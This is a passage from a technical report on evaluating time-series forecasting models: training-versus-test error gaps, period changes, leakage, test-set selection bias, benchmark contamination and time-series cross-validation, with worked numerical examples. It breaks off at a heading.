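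The held-out windows should be spread over the whole training period, in blocks. *Sim2Real for Environmental Neural Processes* (2023), which trains networks on weather-station data, does this so that slow changes such as El Niño don't make its training, validation and test data differ. It repeats a cycle of 19 days for training, 2 for validation and 2.5 for testing, and discards 2 days at each boundary to limit leakage between neighbouring times. The discarded days are about a fifth of the data. Long forecasting windows need wider gaps, because a training window must not share values with a held-out target.

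The held-out blocks have training data on both sides, so they may be a little easier to forecast than a period with training data only before it, which would understate the fitting part. If the forecaster also uses these blocks to decide when to stop training, their error becomes a validation error and will also be too low. With few held-out blocks, chance can also produce a difference of 0.03.

The period part combines a change in noise and a change in the pattern. Dividing all three errors by the naive forecast's error on the same windows helps separate them. Suppose the naive errors are 0.40 on the training and held-out windows and 0.30 on the test windows.

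| | Training | Held out, same period | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Naive forecast's error | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The ratio of the model's error to the naive error worsens between the training and held-out windows because the model was fitted to the training windows. It then hardly changes between the held-out and test windows. The test period was easier, and the pattern the model had learned still held. If the naive error on the test windows had been 0.20, the test ratio would have been 1.2, and the forecaster would have reason to think that the pattern had changed.

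### Nine benchmark datasets

Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, studied how forecasts fare when real series change between the training and test periods. They used nine public datasets, each a set of series recorded side by side, called channels, and trained seven types of model in two ways. An all-channel model forecasts every channel from the past of all the channels. A separate-channel model forecasts each channel from its own past alone, with one set of weights shared by all of them. The separate-channel model had a test MSE more than 10% lower in 95 of 120 comparisons and more than 10% higher in only nine, even though the all-channel model had strictly more information.

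The table shows the linear model at a horizon of 96 steps (36 weeks for influenza). The ETT datasets contain two years of electricity transformer readings, taken hourly for ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes for ETTm1 and ETTm2. The number of windows per weight follows from the length of each dataset and the usual splits. *Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives these as 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test for ETT, and 70%, 10% and 20% for the others.

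| Dataset | Channels | Training windows per weight, all-channel model (rough) | Test MSE, all-channel | Test MSE, separate-channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 7 | 15 | 0.514 | 0.386 |
| ETTh2 | 7 | 15 | 1.520 | 0.319 |
| ETTm1 | 7 | 60 | 0.433 | 0.351 |
| ETTm2 | 7 | 60 | 0.269 | 0.189 |
| Electricity | 321 | 0.6 | 0.444 | 0.196 |
| Weather | 21 | 18 | 0.165 | 0.202 |
| Influenza | 7 | 3 | 2.436 | 2.857 |

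Han and colleagues attribute the pattern to changes in the series between the two periods. They measure these changes with the autocorrelation function, which gives the correlation between a series and its own values a given number of steps earlier. These correlations determine the weights of a linear forecasting model. With a single lag, the best weight is the lag-1 autocorrelation, as with $\phi$ above. The weights of the separate-channel model depend only on the sum of the channels' autocorrelations, while the weights of the all-channel model depend on each channel's autocorrelations and on the correlations between channels.

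For each channel, they added up the squared differences between the training and test autocorrelations over all lags. The largest total was between 5 and 8 on each ETT dataset, 15 on Weather, 24 on a road traffic dataset and 32 on Electricity. They then averaged the autocorrelation over channels and compared it in the same way. On seven of the nine datasets this average changed less than most individual channels did, because changes in different channels partly cancel. On ETTh2 its total was 0.37, about a twentieth of the largest total for a single channel. One ETTh2 channel and one Electricity customer changed because of an anomaly in the training period, while in the influenza data and the Weather wind speeds the trend changed.

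#### How much is ordinary overfitting

Their argument for period change as the main cause rests on a split of the test error. Let $W_{\text{train}}$ be the least-squares weights for the training data, and $W_{\text{test}}$ the weights that would have fitted the test data best. With test inputs $A$ and $n$ test windows,

$$E_{\text{test}} = E_{\text{best}} + \frac{1}{n}\left\lVert A\,(W_{\text{train}}-W_{\text{test}})\right\rVert^2,$$

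where $E_{\text{best}}$ is the error of $W_{\text{test}}$ on the test data. Han and colleagues treat this as an approximation, but for plain least squares it is exact, because the errors of the best fit are at right angles to the inputs. They plot the parts as bar charts, with $E_{\text{best}}$ under the label "test error" and the ordinary test error under "gen error". On all nine datasets the all-channel model had the lower training error and the lower $E_{\text{best}}$. Its last term, the cost of carrying over weights from the training period, was usually more than ten times the separate-channel model's.

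That tenfold difference does not show that the data changed between the training and test periods. Both sets of weights are fitted to finite, noisy data, so they would differ even on a stationary series. With seven channels, the all-channel model has seven times as many weights per forecast step as the separate-channel model and learns from one-seventh as many windows. If the noise is independent across channels, fitting noise alone would make the all-channel model's added error 49 times as large. On Electricity and the traffic data, the all-channel linear model has more weights per step than training windows, so it can reach a training error of zero. Much of its poor performance there is likely due to ordinary overfitting.

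ETTh1 and ETTh2 make a cleaner comparison because they have the same length, number of channels and split. The all-channel model therefore has the same number of windows per weight on both, so the number of weights cannot explain why using all the channels raised the test MSE by a third on ETTh1 but multiplied it by 4.8 on ETTh2.

Han and colleagues subtracted each channel's last known value from its inputs, forecast the change from that value and added a penalty on large weights. Without the subtraction, the all-channel linear model had a test MSE of 0.711 on ETTh2 at a horizon of 48, against 0.226 for the separate-channel model. Subtraction with a negligible penalty lowered the all-channel model's MSE to 0.335, removing about three quarters of the excess with almost the same number of weights. A heavier penalty lowered it to 0.239. Subtracting the last value makes the model insensitive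 to the level of the series, so most of the excess probably came from a change in level between the training and test periods. The part that the heavier penalty removed looks more like ordinary overfitting, though a penalty also makes a model less sensitive to change.

Training outliers may also have contributed. When Han and colleagues trained an all-channel Transformer on absolute instead of squared errors, which reduces the influence of extreme values, its test MSE on ETTh2 fell from 1.031 to 0.463. On Electricity it hardly changed, going from 0.250 to 0.253. Fan and colleagues went further than subtracting one value. Their method estimates a level and a scale for each input window and a separate pair for the values to be forecast, because these can change between the two. On unscaled ETTh1 data at a horizon of 168, it cut the MSE of the Informer network by 54% but that of the N-BEATS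 network by only 4%. The same change between periods can therefore raise one network's error far more than another's.

Weather is the exception that the autocorrelation measure does not predict. The autocorrelation of its most changed channel shifted about twice as much as that of any ETT channel, and the all-channel linear model has roughly as many windows per weight as on ETTh2. Yet the separate-channel model's MSE was 22% higher than the all-channel model's. Han and colleagues explain that knowing the other weather variables improved the forecasts more than the carried-over weights harmed them. A simple neural network also did worse with separate channels on Weather, while gradient-boosted trees and both Transformers did better. Autocorrelation also leaves out changes in the size of the swings. If a test period has the same autocorrelations but twice the standard deviation, its MSE is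 four times as high, and the measure would show no change.

#### What the standard splits compare

Splitting a dataset by date guarantees some differences between periods. The Weather dataset covers only 2020 in Germany, so a 70/10/20 split trains the model on 1 January to mid-September, validates it on the next five weeks and tests it on mid-October to the end of December. The test period has no spring or summer, and the training period has no late autumn. Test error can still be used to rank models, but whether it is higher or lower than training error depends mainly on whether German weather is easier to forecast in November than in July.

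On the influenza data, the test period is much harder than the training period. With each channel scaled in the usual way, a forecast that always gave the training mean would have a training MSE of about 1. In Han and colleagues' results, all seven methods, trained either way, had a test MSE above 2.3. Any method that beat the constant forecast in training must therefore have a test MSE more than 1.3 above its training MSE, however carefully its fitting was controlled. Han and colleagues tabulate only test errors, which aren't enough to determine the sign of the gap on the other datasets.

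### How much difficulty varies within one test set

Difficulty also varies within a single test period. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) plotted DLinear's forecasts of transformer oil temperature from ETTm2 for the test windows with the highest MSE, the lowest MSE and the MSE closest to the average. They then did the same for four other networks and the remaining channels. The plots carry no error figures, but they show forecasts of very different quality from one model within one test set. They point out that a window with an abrupt shift or an extreme outlier will have a high error because of the data, even when the model is adequate, and recommend looking at the distribution of errors over windows alongside the average.

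The average test error can depend heavily on a few difficult windows. If 5% of the windows have an MSE of 10 and the rest have an MSE of 1, the average is 1.45. If the test period starts a little later and misses the difficult stretch, the average is 1.0. With the same weights, this change can move the test error from above the training error to below it.

The risk that the test set is unusually easy or hard is greatest when it holds few windows. *QuitoBench* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, GIFT-Eval, because at long horizons it may test a series on only one or two windows, so the headline error depends on where they happen to end. QuitoBench instead forecasts from every possible origin, which gives 1,025 windows per hourly series at its longest horizon, 512 steps. However, consecutive windows overlap almost completely, and the test period of about 1,536 hours (64 days) holds only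 three 512-step windows that do not overlap. Using every origin stops the error from depending on where one or two windows end, but the result still describes only that 64-day period.

A forecaster can measure this variation on the training period and use it to judge the part of the gap that is due to the period. *Hopformer* (2026) averages the error at each rolling forecast origin over training runs with different random seeds, then takes the standard deviation across origins to describe how much the difficulty of the task changes over time. It reports the variation between seeds separately because that reflects only the randomness of training. The same calculation works on held-out blocks from the training period, provided the blocks are about as long as the test period. In the earlier example, the held-out error was 0.33 and the test error was 0.24. If the errors on the held-out blocks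 have a standard deviation of 0.06, the test error is 1.5 standard deviations below their average, which an ordinary run of easy weeks would explain. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the test error is 4.5 standard deviations below the average, and the test period would be far easier than is usual in the training period.

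## When a small or reversed gap hides a fault

A small or negative gap between training and test error often has a harmless explanation, such as a sound model or an easy test period. It can also occur because the model missed part of the pattern, information leaked from the test period, or the forecaster picked the model by its test error. Forecasters need evidence beyond the two errors to tell these cases apart.

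### Underfitting

Suppose a shop's daily sales are independent noise with a variance of 1 around a constant level, plus 2 extra units every Saturday. One model forecasts the overall average every day. Another forecasts a separate average for each weekday. With 700 training days, the expected errors are:

| Model | Weights | Training MSE | Test MSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall average | 1 | 1.488 | 1.491 | 0.003 |
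| One average per weekday | 7 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 0.020 |

The missed Saturday pattern adds 0.49 to both the training and test errors of the simpler model, so it does not change the gap between them. This underfitted model has the smaller gap, although its test error is almost 50% higher. Comparing it with a naive forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier does not expose the fault either, because the naive forecast has a higher expected MSE of 2. If the noise variance fell to 0.8 in the test period, both models would have a reversed gap of about −0.2.

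The fault does show up when the errors are examined in time order. The simpler model forecasts about 1.7 units too low every Saturday and 0.3 too high on every other day, so its errors are correlated with those a week earlier. The naive forecast's errors on a random walk are uncorrelated because they contain no predictable pattern.

### The Ljung-Box test

The Ljung-Box test checks whether forecast errors are more correlated over time than chance would produce. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend running it on errors from held-out data, which remain somewhat correlated when a model underfits.

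1. Collect $T$ one-step forecast errors $e_1,\dots,e_T$ from held-out data and keep them in time order.
2. For each lag $k$ from 1 to some limit $h$, compute the autocorrelation, which compares each error with the one $k$ steps earlier:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(e_t-\bar e)(e_{t-k}-\bar e)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-\bar e)^2}.$$

3. Combine the squared autocorrelations into one number:

$$Q = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{T-k}.$$

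4. Compare $Q$ with a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom. A value above the distribution's 95% point would occur less than 5% of the time if the errors were uncorrelated.

If 200 held-out errors from the model that ignores Saturdays have their expected autocorrelations, 0.33 at lags 7 and 14 and about −0.05 at the other lags up to 14, then $Q$ with $h=14$ is about 54, far above the 95% point of 23.7. The weekday model's errors are pure noise, so its $Q$ would average about 14. With $h=5$, however, the model that ignores Saturdays would pass easily, with a $Q$ of 3.1 against a limit of 11.1.

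The limit $h$ therefore has to be longer than one season. Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, suggests 10 lags for non-seasonal data and two full seasons for seasonal data. The `checkresiduals` function (R Documentation, *Check that residuals from a time series model look like white noise*) uses the same numbers by default but caps both at a fifth of the series length. In Hyndman's simulations of pure noise, a test at the 5% level with 10 lags gave false alarms about 6.5% of the time with 50 errors and 6% with 100.

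Textbook versions of the test subtract the number of fitted parameters from the degrees of freedom. MathWorks' *Residual Diagnostics*, for example, subtracts the number of coefficients in the fitted linear model, because fitting has already removed some correlation from the training errors. A network can have thousands of weights, and subtracting them all would make the degrees of freedom negative. Held-out errors avoid this problem because the model was not fitted to the held-out data.

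With enough data, nearly every model fails the autocorrelation test. Among 50,000 errors, an autocorrelation of 0.03 at a single lag adds 45 to $Q$, enough to clearly fail a test over 14 lags. Yet using the error at that lag to correct each forecast would lower the MSE by only the square of the autocorrelation, or less than 0.1%. Hyndman advises asking whether a better model can be found, and sometimes none can. The forecasts may still be usable. OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* notes that autocorrelated errors leave forecasts unbiased but usually make their prediction intervals wider than necessary.

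Correlated errors have two other common causes. The first is overlap between multi-step forecasts, which correlates the errors of even the best possible forecasts. The forecaster can avoid this by testing only the first step of each forecast, from successive origins. The second is a change of level in the test period, which produces long runs of errors with the same sign. If the errors are correlated in the test period but not on held-out blocks from the training period, a change between the two periods is the likelier explanation.

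Training a second model on the errors is a more direct check. Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, trained a Transformer forecaster and then another Transformer to predict its errors over the training period. Subtracting a scaled version of the predicted error lowered the test error on standard benchmarks, so the original network had left a learnable pattern in its errors. They averaged overlapping multi-step forecasts before computing the errors, which would make the errors correlated even for an ideal forecaster, so the lower test error is better evidence of underfitting than a failed Ljung-Box test on those errors would be.

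### One leak followed through ten months

Leakage makes test error too low, unlike underfitting, which leaves it too high. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing, decomposing or normalising a whole series before splitting it, because each step can carry later values into earlier ones. They give the same warning about summary features that change over time.

The ten monthly values from the start of this report show how smoothing does it:

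12, 15, 14, 18, 20, 19, 23, 25, 24, 28

Suppose a forecaster smooths a monthly series by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, then gives the model last month's smoothed value and the two latest raw values. To forecast month 10, the model receives the raw values for months 8 and 9, which are 25 and 24. The smoothed value for month 9 is (25 + 24 + 28)/3, or about 25.67, which includes the 28 that the model is supposed to forecast. The model can recover 28 exactly by multiplying the smoothed value by 3 and subtracting 25 and 24.

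The same rule works for every window, so least squares finds it in the training data. Training and test error are then both zero, and there is no gap. The model would also have zero error on pure noise. In real use, month 10 has not happened yet, so the smoothed value for month 9 can only average the two known months, which gives 24.5. The rule then forecasts 24.5, which is off by 3.5.

One way to test for this kind of leak is to pick a forecast origin, delete every later value, rebuild the model's inputs from the raw data and see whether any of them changes. Here the smoothed input changes from 25.67 to 24.5. An easy test period can also give a low test error, but it would not make the inputs change. A second check is to run the whole forecasting procedure on a simulated random walk, where a model that clearly beats the naive forecast must be getting information it should not have.

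Normalising with the mean and standard deviation of the whole series is usually a milder leak. Plain least squares with an intercept gives the same forecasts whatever the scaling constants. A network with a weight penalty can be affected, because the penalty pulls its forecasts towards the scaled zero. If the scaling used all ten months, that zero is 19.8, while the average of the first seven months is 17.3, so the penalty pulls forecasts towards a level that already reflects the higher later values.

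Some leaks come from working hours rather than the mathematics. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts one day ahead using statistics for the whole current day, which are complete only at midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from 9 to 5, they receive it only on the day it describes.

### How much leakage lowers reported error

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of building windows before splitting the data. They trained a small LSTM network on 1,462 days of temperatures, with a ten-day input in the main experiments. In the leaky version, they cut the whole series into windows and then split the windows, while in the clean version they split the series first and built windows within each part. They compared an 80/20 split by date with 10-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of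 the data after training on the rest. They repeated each setting up to ten times, for 480 runs in total.

| Evaluation | Lag step | Clean RMSE | Leaky RMSE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 split | 1 | 1.660 | 1.657 | 0.2% |
| 80/20 split | 2 | 1.753 | 1.796 | −2.5% |
| 80/20 split | 3 | 2.033 | 1.980 | 2.6% |
| 10-fold | 1 | 1.936 | 1.865 | 3.7% |
| 10-fold | 2 | 2.087 | 1.684 | 19.3% |
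| 10-fold | 3 | 2.893 | 2.299 | 20.5% |

RMSE is root-mean-square error, and a longer lag step means forecasting further ahead. The small differences for the 80/20 split are expected, because test inputs may legitimately include data from the training period.

The 20% figures are harder to attribute to leakage. With ten folds, only about a dozen of the roughly 1,300 training windows contain values the model later has to forecast. The clean runs at lag step 2 also varied far more than the leaky ones, with standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.01, so a few bad runs may explain much of the difference there. If the clean version joined the separated training blocks, that would also have created windows with a false jump in the middle and made the clean error worse.

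Leaks between series can be larger. A global model can learn about a shock from one series and use it to forecast another over the same dates. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) tested this with the stock market crash of early 2020 in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. They trained a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei, but not the S&P 500. The data for the seven indices ended in December 2019 in one version and December 2020 in the other.

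Averaged over ten runs, the mean absolute error on the S&P 500 up to 1 May 2020 was 190 with the overlap and 217 without it, a reduction of 12%. The overlap helped in eight of the ten runs. For the rest of the year the averages were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. Only about 1,600 of the 205,000 training values contained leaked data. The versions also differed in their tuned settings and in how recent their stock data were, but neither difference explains well why the overlap stopped helping after the crash.

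Meyer and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which the bus, road and train series closely resembled the target, metro ridership. The forecasts had a mean absolute error of 248 when those series covered the test period in the training data, and 439 when they stopped before it.

Deleting the later values of the target series would not reveal a leak like this, because the information is already in the model's weights. The forecaster has to end every training series at the same date, retrain the model and compare the test errors. If the low test error came from a calm period, it will stay low after retraining.

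### Choosing a model by its test error

Test error is a fair estimate only if it played no part in choosing the model. Suppose a forecaster tries ten equally good models and reports the one with the lowest test error. If the ten test errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all of them exceed the mean plus $x$ standard deviations is $(1-\Phi(x))^{10}$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is about one half at $x=-1.5$, so the lowest error is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

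Take the earlier linear model with 20 weights, whose expected errors were 0.90 in training and 1.10 in testing, with a standard deviation of 0.32 on 24 test points. Different models tested on the same points share most of their luck, and if their scores have a correlation of 0.9, only 0.10 of that spread separates one from another. The lowest of several scores is then expected to be:

| Models tried | Standard deviations below average | Lowest test error | Gap |
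|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Trying 40 models is enough to reverse the gap on average, although each one would still have an error of 1.10 on new data.

The ten runs without overlap in the S&P 500 experiment show the effect on real scores. Their errors up to May had a mean of 216.9 and a standard deviation of 17.2, so the formula predicts a best score of about 190. The actual best was 189.4, or 13% below the mean, an improvement about as large as the one the leak produced. Over the rest of the year, that run was only 4% better than average and ranked fifth. Some differences between the runs were probably real, since the second-best run up to May was the best afterwards.

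Choosing the stopping point by test error has the same effect, with every epoch as a candidate. This happens easily without a validation set, because early stopping can then monitor only the training error or the test error. The choice of datasets matters too. Meyer and colleagues cite research by Roque and colleagues in which choosing just four favourable test sets could make 46% of the compared models look best.

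The final training and test errors don't show whether a forecaster has done this. Checking requires a record of how many candidates were tried and which data were used to choose between them. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) tries up to 40 settings for each model and picks the winner on validation data alone. This makes the winner's validation error too low, but not its test error. *Hopformer* searches over input lengths and learning rates with one random seed, picks the setting with the lowest validation error, and retrains it with two new seeds without further tuning. Nested validation goes further by repeating the choice inside each training period.

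If the test error has already influenced the choice of model, the forecaster needs a later period that no one has used. New seeds on the old test set will expose a lucky seed, but a setting that happens to suit those weeks will still look good. If a reversed gap is harmless, the average candidate will have one too, so reporting the mean over all the runs is an easy first check.

### Benchmarks in the training data of pretrained models

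A time series foundation model is a network that trains once on a very large collection of series and then forecasts new series without further fitting. Users rarely have the model's training error, so they judge it by its test error on public benchmarks. Developers often draw the training data from the same public archives as the benchmarks.

Meyer and colleagues checked 401 datasets against the training data of 22 forecasting models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Overlaps are hard to spot because archives rename and rescale datasets. For example, Elecdemand is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset, with the values divided by 1,000.

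Evidence is mixed on how much training on test series improves scores. The strongest sign of a large effect comes from GIFT-Eval, which compares the original Moirai model, trained on some of the benchmark's test series, with a version trained on data that excluded them. Meyer and colleagues summarize the original's advantage in mean absolute percentage error as 8 percentage points for short horizons, 15 for medium ones and 29 for long ones. The advantage was 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. The published table repeats the medium- and long-horizon results for hourly Seattle traffic as another dataset's short- and medium-horizon results. This looks like a copying error and makes the averages less reliable.

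Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect. They compared US rain gauges whose records they had found, value by value, in the training files of the model Chronos with nearby gauges not listed there, over the same years. Chronos forecast the gauges in its training files slightly worse than the others. So did five models whose published training data did not include those gauges, which suggests that rainfall there was harder to predict. After adjusting for this, they put the largest advantage consistent with the data at about 5% to 6% of the model's loss. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

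They also planted copies of rainfall records in a small training set and trained six existing models further on it. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but one version of Moirai showed no sign of memorising them after 320. They estimate that Chronos saw each day of the real gauge records only about once in its original training, which is below that range. The result for TimesFM was less reassuring, because it also improved on series after seeing only near-copies or blends of them.

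A low error is poor evidence that a model has seen a benchmark. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether six models had seen benchmark datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a detector that used only the model's loss scored 0.04. A smooth seasonal series gives a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. Their best method, which briefly trains the model on the dataset and tracks how fast it improves, scored only 0.125.

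Testing on new data is safer. Meyer and colleagues propose that every test value should be later than the last training date of any model in the comparison, which rules out both direct copies and shocks learned from other series. However, the difference between the resulting error and the error on an older benchmark does not measure contamination, because one period may be easier to forecast than the other. Yang and colleagues found that Chronos's loss was about 8% lower on rainfall windows from after June 2024, which it could not have been trained on, than on windows from the same group of gauges in 2010–2014. To check whether a model's good score on an old benchmark comes from exposure, a forecaster can compare it, on the same old and new windows, with a second model that was never trained on that benchmark. If both models do better on the old data by a similar amount, the old data were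 probably easier.

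## How cross-validation works on time series

A forecaster can use the gap between a model's training and test error to infer whether another model would have forecast better, but it is more direct to estimate each candidate's error on unseen data. In the shop example, the error on held-out days would be about 1.49 for the single overall average and about 1.01 for the weekday averages, so the forecaster could choose between them without looking at either training error. Training error is then useful mainly for telling overfitting from underfitting.

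An estimate from one test period is weak, however. *Modeling time series with tidy resampling*, a tutorial for the tidymodels R packages, fits a standard linear forecasting model to monthly US alcohol sales from many successive origins. The average percentage error was 2.4% at the easiest origin, 5.5% at the hardest and 3.7% overall. If the training error had been 3.5%, the test error would have been lower than the training error at no less than a quarter of the origins and higher at more than half. Svetunkov (2025) adds in *Rolling Origin* that one outlier or shift of level in a single test period can make a poor model beat a better one.

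### Fixed and rolling origins

If a series has twelve monthly values and the last four are kept for testing, fixed-origin evaluation trains the model once on values 1–8 and forecasts values 9–12 from there. This gives one forecast at each horizon from one to four steps, so the average error mixes four different tasks, each measured once.

Rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward and forecasts again. With a one-step horizon it has four rounds, and the training set can either expand or slide:

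| Round | Expanding training set | Sliding training set | Test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1–9 | 2–9 | 10 |
| 3 | 1–10 | 3–10 | 11 |
| 4 | 1–11 | 4–11 | 12 |

The expanding version uses all the history available at each origin, which suits short series. Its early rounds train on less data than the final model will have, so it slightly overstates the final model's error. For a linear model with 20 weights and a noise variance of 1, the expected error is 1.20 with 100 training windows and 1.10 with 200. Expanding from 100 to 200 windows gives an average of about 1.14.

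The sliding version drops the oldest training point each time it adds a new one. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this can help autoregressive machine-learning models, which give an old window as much weight as a recent one. For short series, they also suggest expanding the training set until it is long enough and then sliding it.

With longer horizons, the last origins have too few later points to test every step. For a three-step horizon, only origins 8 and 9 have three later points. Svetunkov describes either stopping at origin 9 or continuing with shorter forecasts. Continuing to origin 11 gives four one-step, three two-step and two three-step forecasts. The two layouts use different origins, so their errors are not directly comparable. *lassopack* (Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer, 2019), a set of programs for the statistics package Stata, provides rolling evaluation at any chosen number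 of steps ahead, with either kind of training set.

Rolling evaluation also gives a fairer measure of the gap between training and test error. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), a copy of a post by Hyndman, reports a rolling one-step error of 22.68 and a training error of 22.50 for one simple method. The difference is under 1%, as expected for a method with almost nothing to fit.

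### Ordinary, blocked and gapped folds

Rolling evaluation tests only four of the twelve points, which leaves much of a short series untested. If the model forecasts each point from the two before it, the series gives ten windows, which the table labels by target, from 3 to 12. K-fold cross-validation tests each of these windows once. Ordinary k-fold assigns windows to folds at random, while blocked k-fold keeps neighbours together. The gapped version also removes the training windows on either side of the test block.

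| Fold | Ordinary: test | Ordinary: training | Blocked: test | Blocked: training | Blocked with gap: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 10 | 3, 4, 6–9, 11, 12 | 3, 4 | 5–12 | 7–12 |
| 2 | 3, 8 | 4–7, 9–12 | 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7–12 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 6, 12 | 3–5, 7–11 | 7, 8 | 3–6, 9–12 | 3, 4, 11, 12 |
| 4 | 4, 9 | 3, 5–8, 10–12 | 9, 10 | 3–8, 11, 12 | 3–6 |
| 5 | 7, 11 | 3–6, 8–10, 12 | 11, 12 | 3–10 | 3–8 |

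In the first ordinary fold, the model predicts point 5 after training on windows 6 and 7, which both contain point 5 as an input. The gap removes every training window that shares a value with a test window. With two lags and a one-step horizon, it removes two windows on each side.

*Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes cross-validation with a single test point $t$ and a gap of $l$ points on each side. The model is trained on points $1$ to $t-l-1$ and $t+l+1$ to $T$, where $T$ is the length of the series. Statisticians call this h-block cross-validation, or hv-block when the test part is a block.

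The gap removes much of the training data from short series. In the table, it leaves only four to six of the eight training windows. Combining it with random folds would be worse, because removing two windows on each side of windows 5 and 10 leaves nothing to train on. The gap also removes many windows from long series when the windows themselves are long. The telescope network from the start of this report takes 300 values and forecasts 300, so a gap that prevents training and test windows from sharing any values removes 599 windows on each side of a test block.

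The choice of folds can noticeably change the error estimate. When Albelali and Ahmed trained their LSTM network on daily temperatures for 50 epochs, ten random folds gave a root-mean-square error of 1.67 and ten blocked folds gave 1.85. The comparison alone doesn't show which is closer to the true error.

K-fold cross-validation trains $k$ networks, and the forecaster normally then trains a final one on all the data. The error estimate therefore applies to the training procedure, including its random starting weights, rather than to one particular set of weights. The $k$ networks can still be used for forecasting. Barrow and Crone study averaging their forecasts in *Cross-validation aggregation for combining autoregressive neural network forecasts*.

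An error estimate from five folds can still be very uncertain. In Hyndman's post, a small neural network that forecasts yearly lynx trappings in Canada has an average root-mean-square error of 932 across five folds, with a standard deviation of 353.

### Retraining the network or only feeding it new data

At each new origin, the forecaster can retrain the network or keep its weights and add the latest values to its inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues call the second option updating and say it is more common for machine-learning models, which are retrained only occasionally. Updating takes almost no computation for a network with fixed-length input windows. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state along the series, must process the series again to rebuild that state.

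*The cost of ensembling* (2025) describes the options by $r$, the number of steps between retrainings. Over 364 test days, retraining daily ($r=1$) takes 364 training runs, retraining weekly ($r=7$) takes 52, and training once takes one. The paper treats daily retraining as needing the most computation and usually being the most accurate.

Retraining less often may reduce accuracy only slightly. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models, five of them neural networks, on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series of mostly online sales. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts about as accurate and required less computation. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports a possible reduction in computation of up to 75% and finds that global models tolerate infrequent retraining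 better than local ones. Both datasets are retail sales, so the result may not apply to series that change abruptly.

The best retraining schedule for a test is the one the forecaster will follow in real use. If a company plans to retrain its network every quarter, retraining it at every origin in the test would evaluate a more up-to-date network than the company will have. If a frozen network and a retrained one are tested at the same origins, and only the frozen network's error rises as the origin moves away from its training period, the series has probably changed.

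### Why random folds can work for autoregressions

Random folds can be valid for time series, even though neighbouring windows share values, when the model is purely autoregressive, meaning that its only inputs are past values of the series it forecasts. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed this in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*. The series must also be stationary, and the model's errors must be uncorrelated, which happens when the model is flexible enough to capture all the dependence between successive values.

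The reasoning starts from one test window. Write its target as $y_t = g(x_t)+\varepsilon_t$, where $x_t$ stands for the inputs, $g$ is the best possible forecast and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with variance $s^2$. If $\hat g$ is the model that k-fold trained on the other folds, its expected squared error is

$$E\left[(y_t-\hat g(x_t))^2\right] = s^2 + E\left[(g(x_t)-\hat g(x_t))^2\right] + 2E\left[\varepsilon_t\,(g(x_t)-\hat g(x_t))\right].$$

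The first two terms, the unavoidable noise and the error from an imperfect model, add up to the error the forecaster wants to know. The third term is zero on fresh data because the model's mistakes can't depend on noise that hasn't happened yet. K-fold gives a fair estimate if the third term is also zero, or close to it, when the training set includes windows from both before and after the test window.

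A model with one lag and one weight $w$ shows why it can be. Least squares misses the true weight by

$$\hat w - w = \frac{\sum_j x_j\,\varepsilon_j}{\sum_j x_j^2},$$

with both sums over the training windows. The third term therefore consists of products of the form $\varepsilon_t x_t x_j \varepsilon_j$, divided by the sum of squares. If training window $j$ is earlier than the test window, $\varepsilon_t$ is the newest piece of noise in the product and has nothing to do with the rest, so the product averages zero. If window $j$ is later, $\varepsilon_j$ is the newest, and the product averages zero again. Sharing values does no harm here because the weights learn from the training windows' noise, which is unrelated to the test window's noise.

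An overfitted model easily meets the condition that errors be uncorrelated, because it has more flexibility than it needs and leaves no pattern in them. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, also states that k-fold's accuracy holds especially for overfitting models. Ordinary k-fold is therefore most dependable for the models that people worry about when they see a gap between training and test error.

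In simulations, Bergmeir and colleagues found that k-fold cross-validation compared favourably with evaluation on a final test period and with methods that remove dependent windows around the test part.

#### A bias in short series

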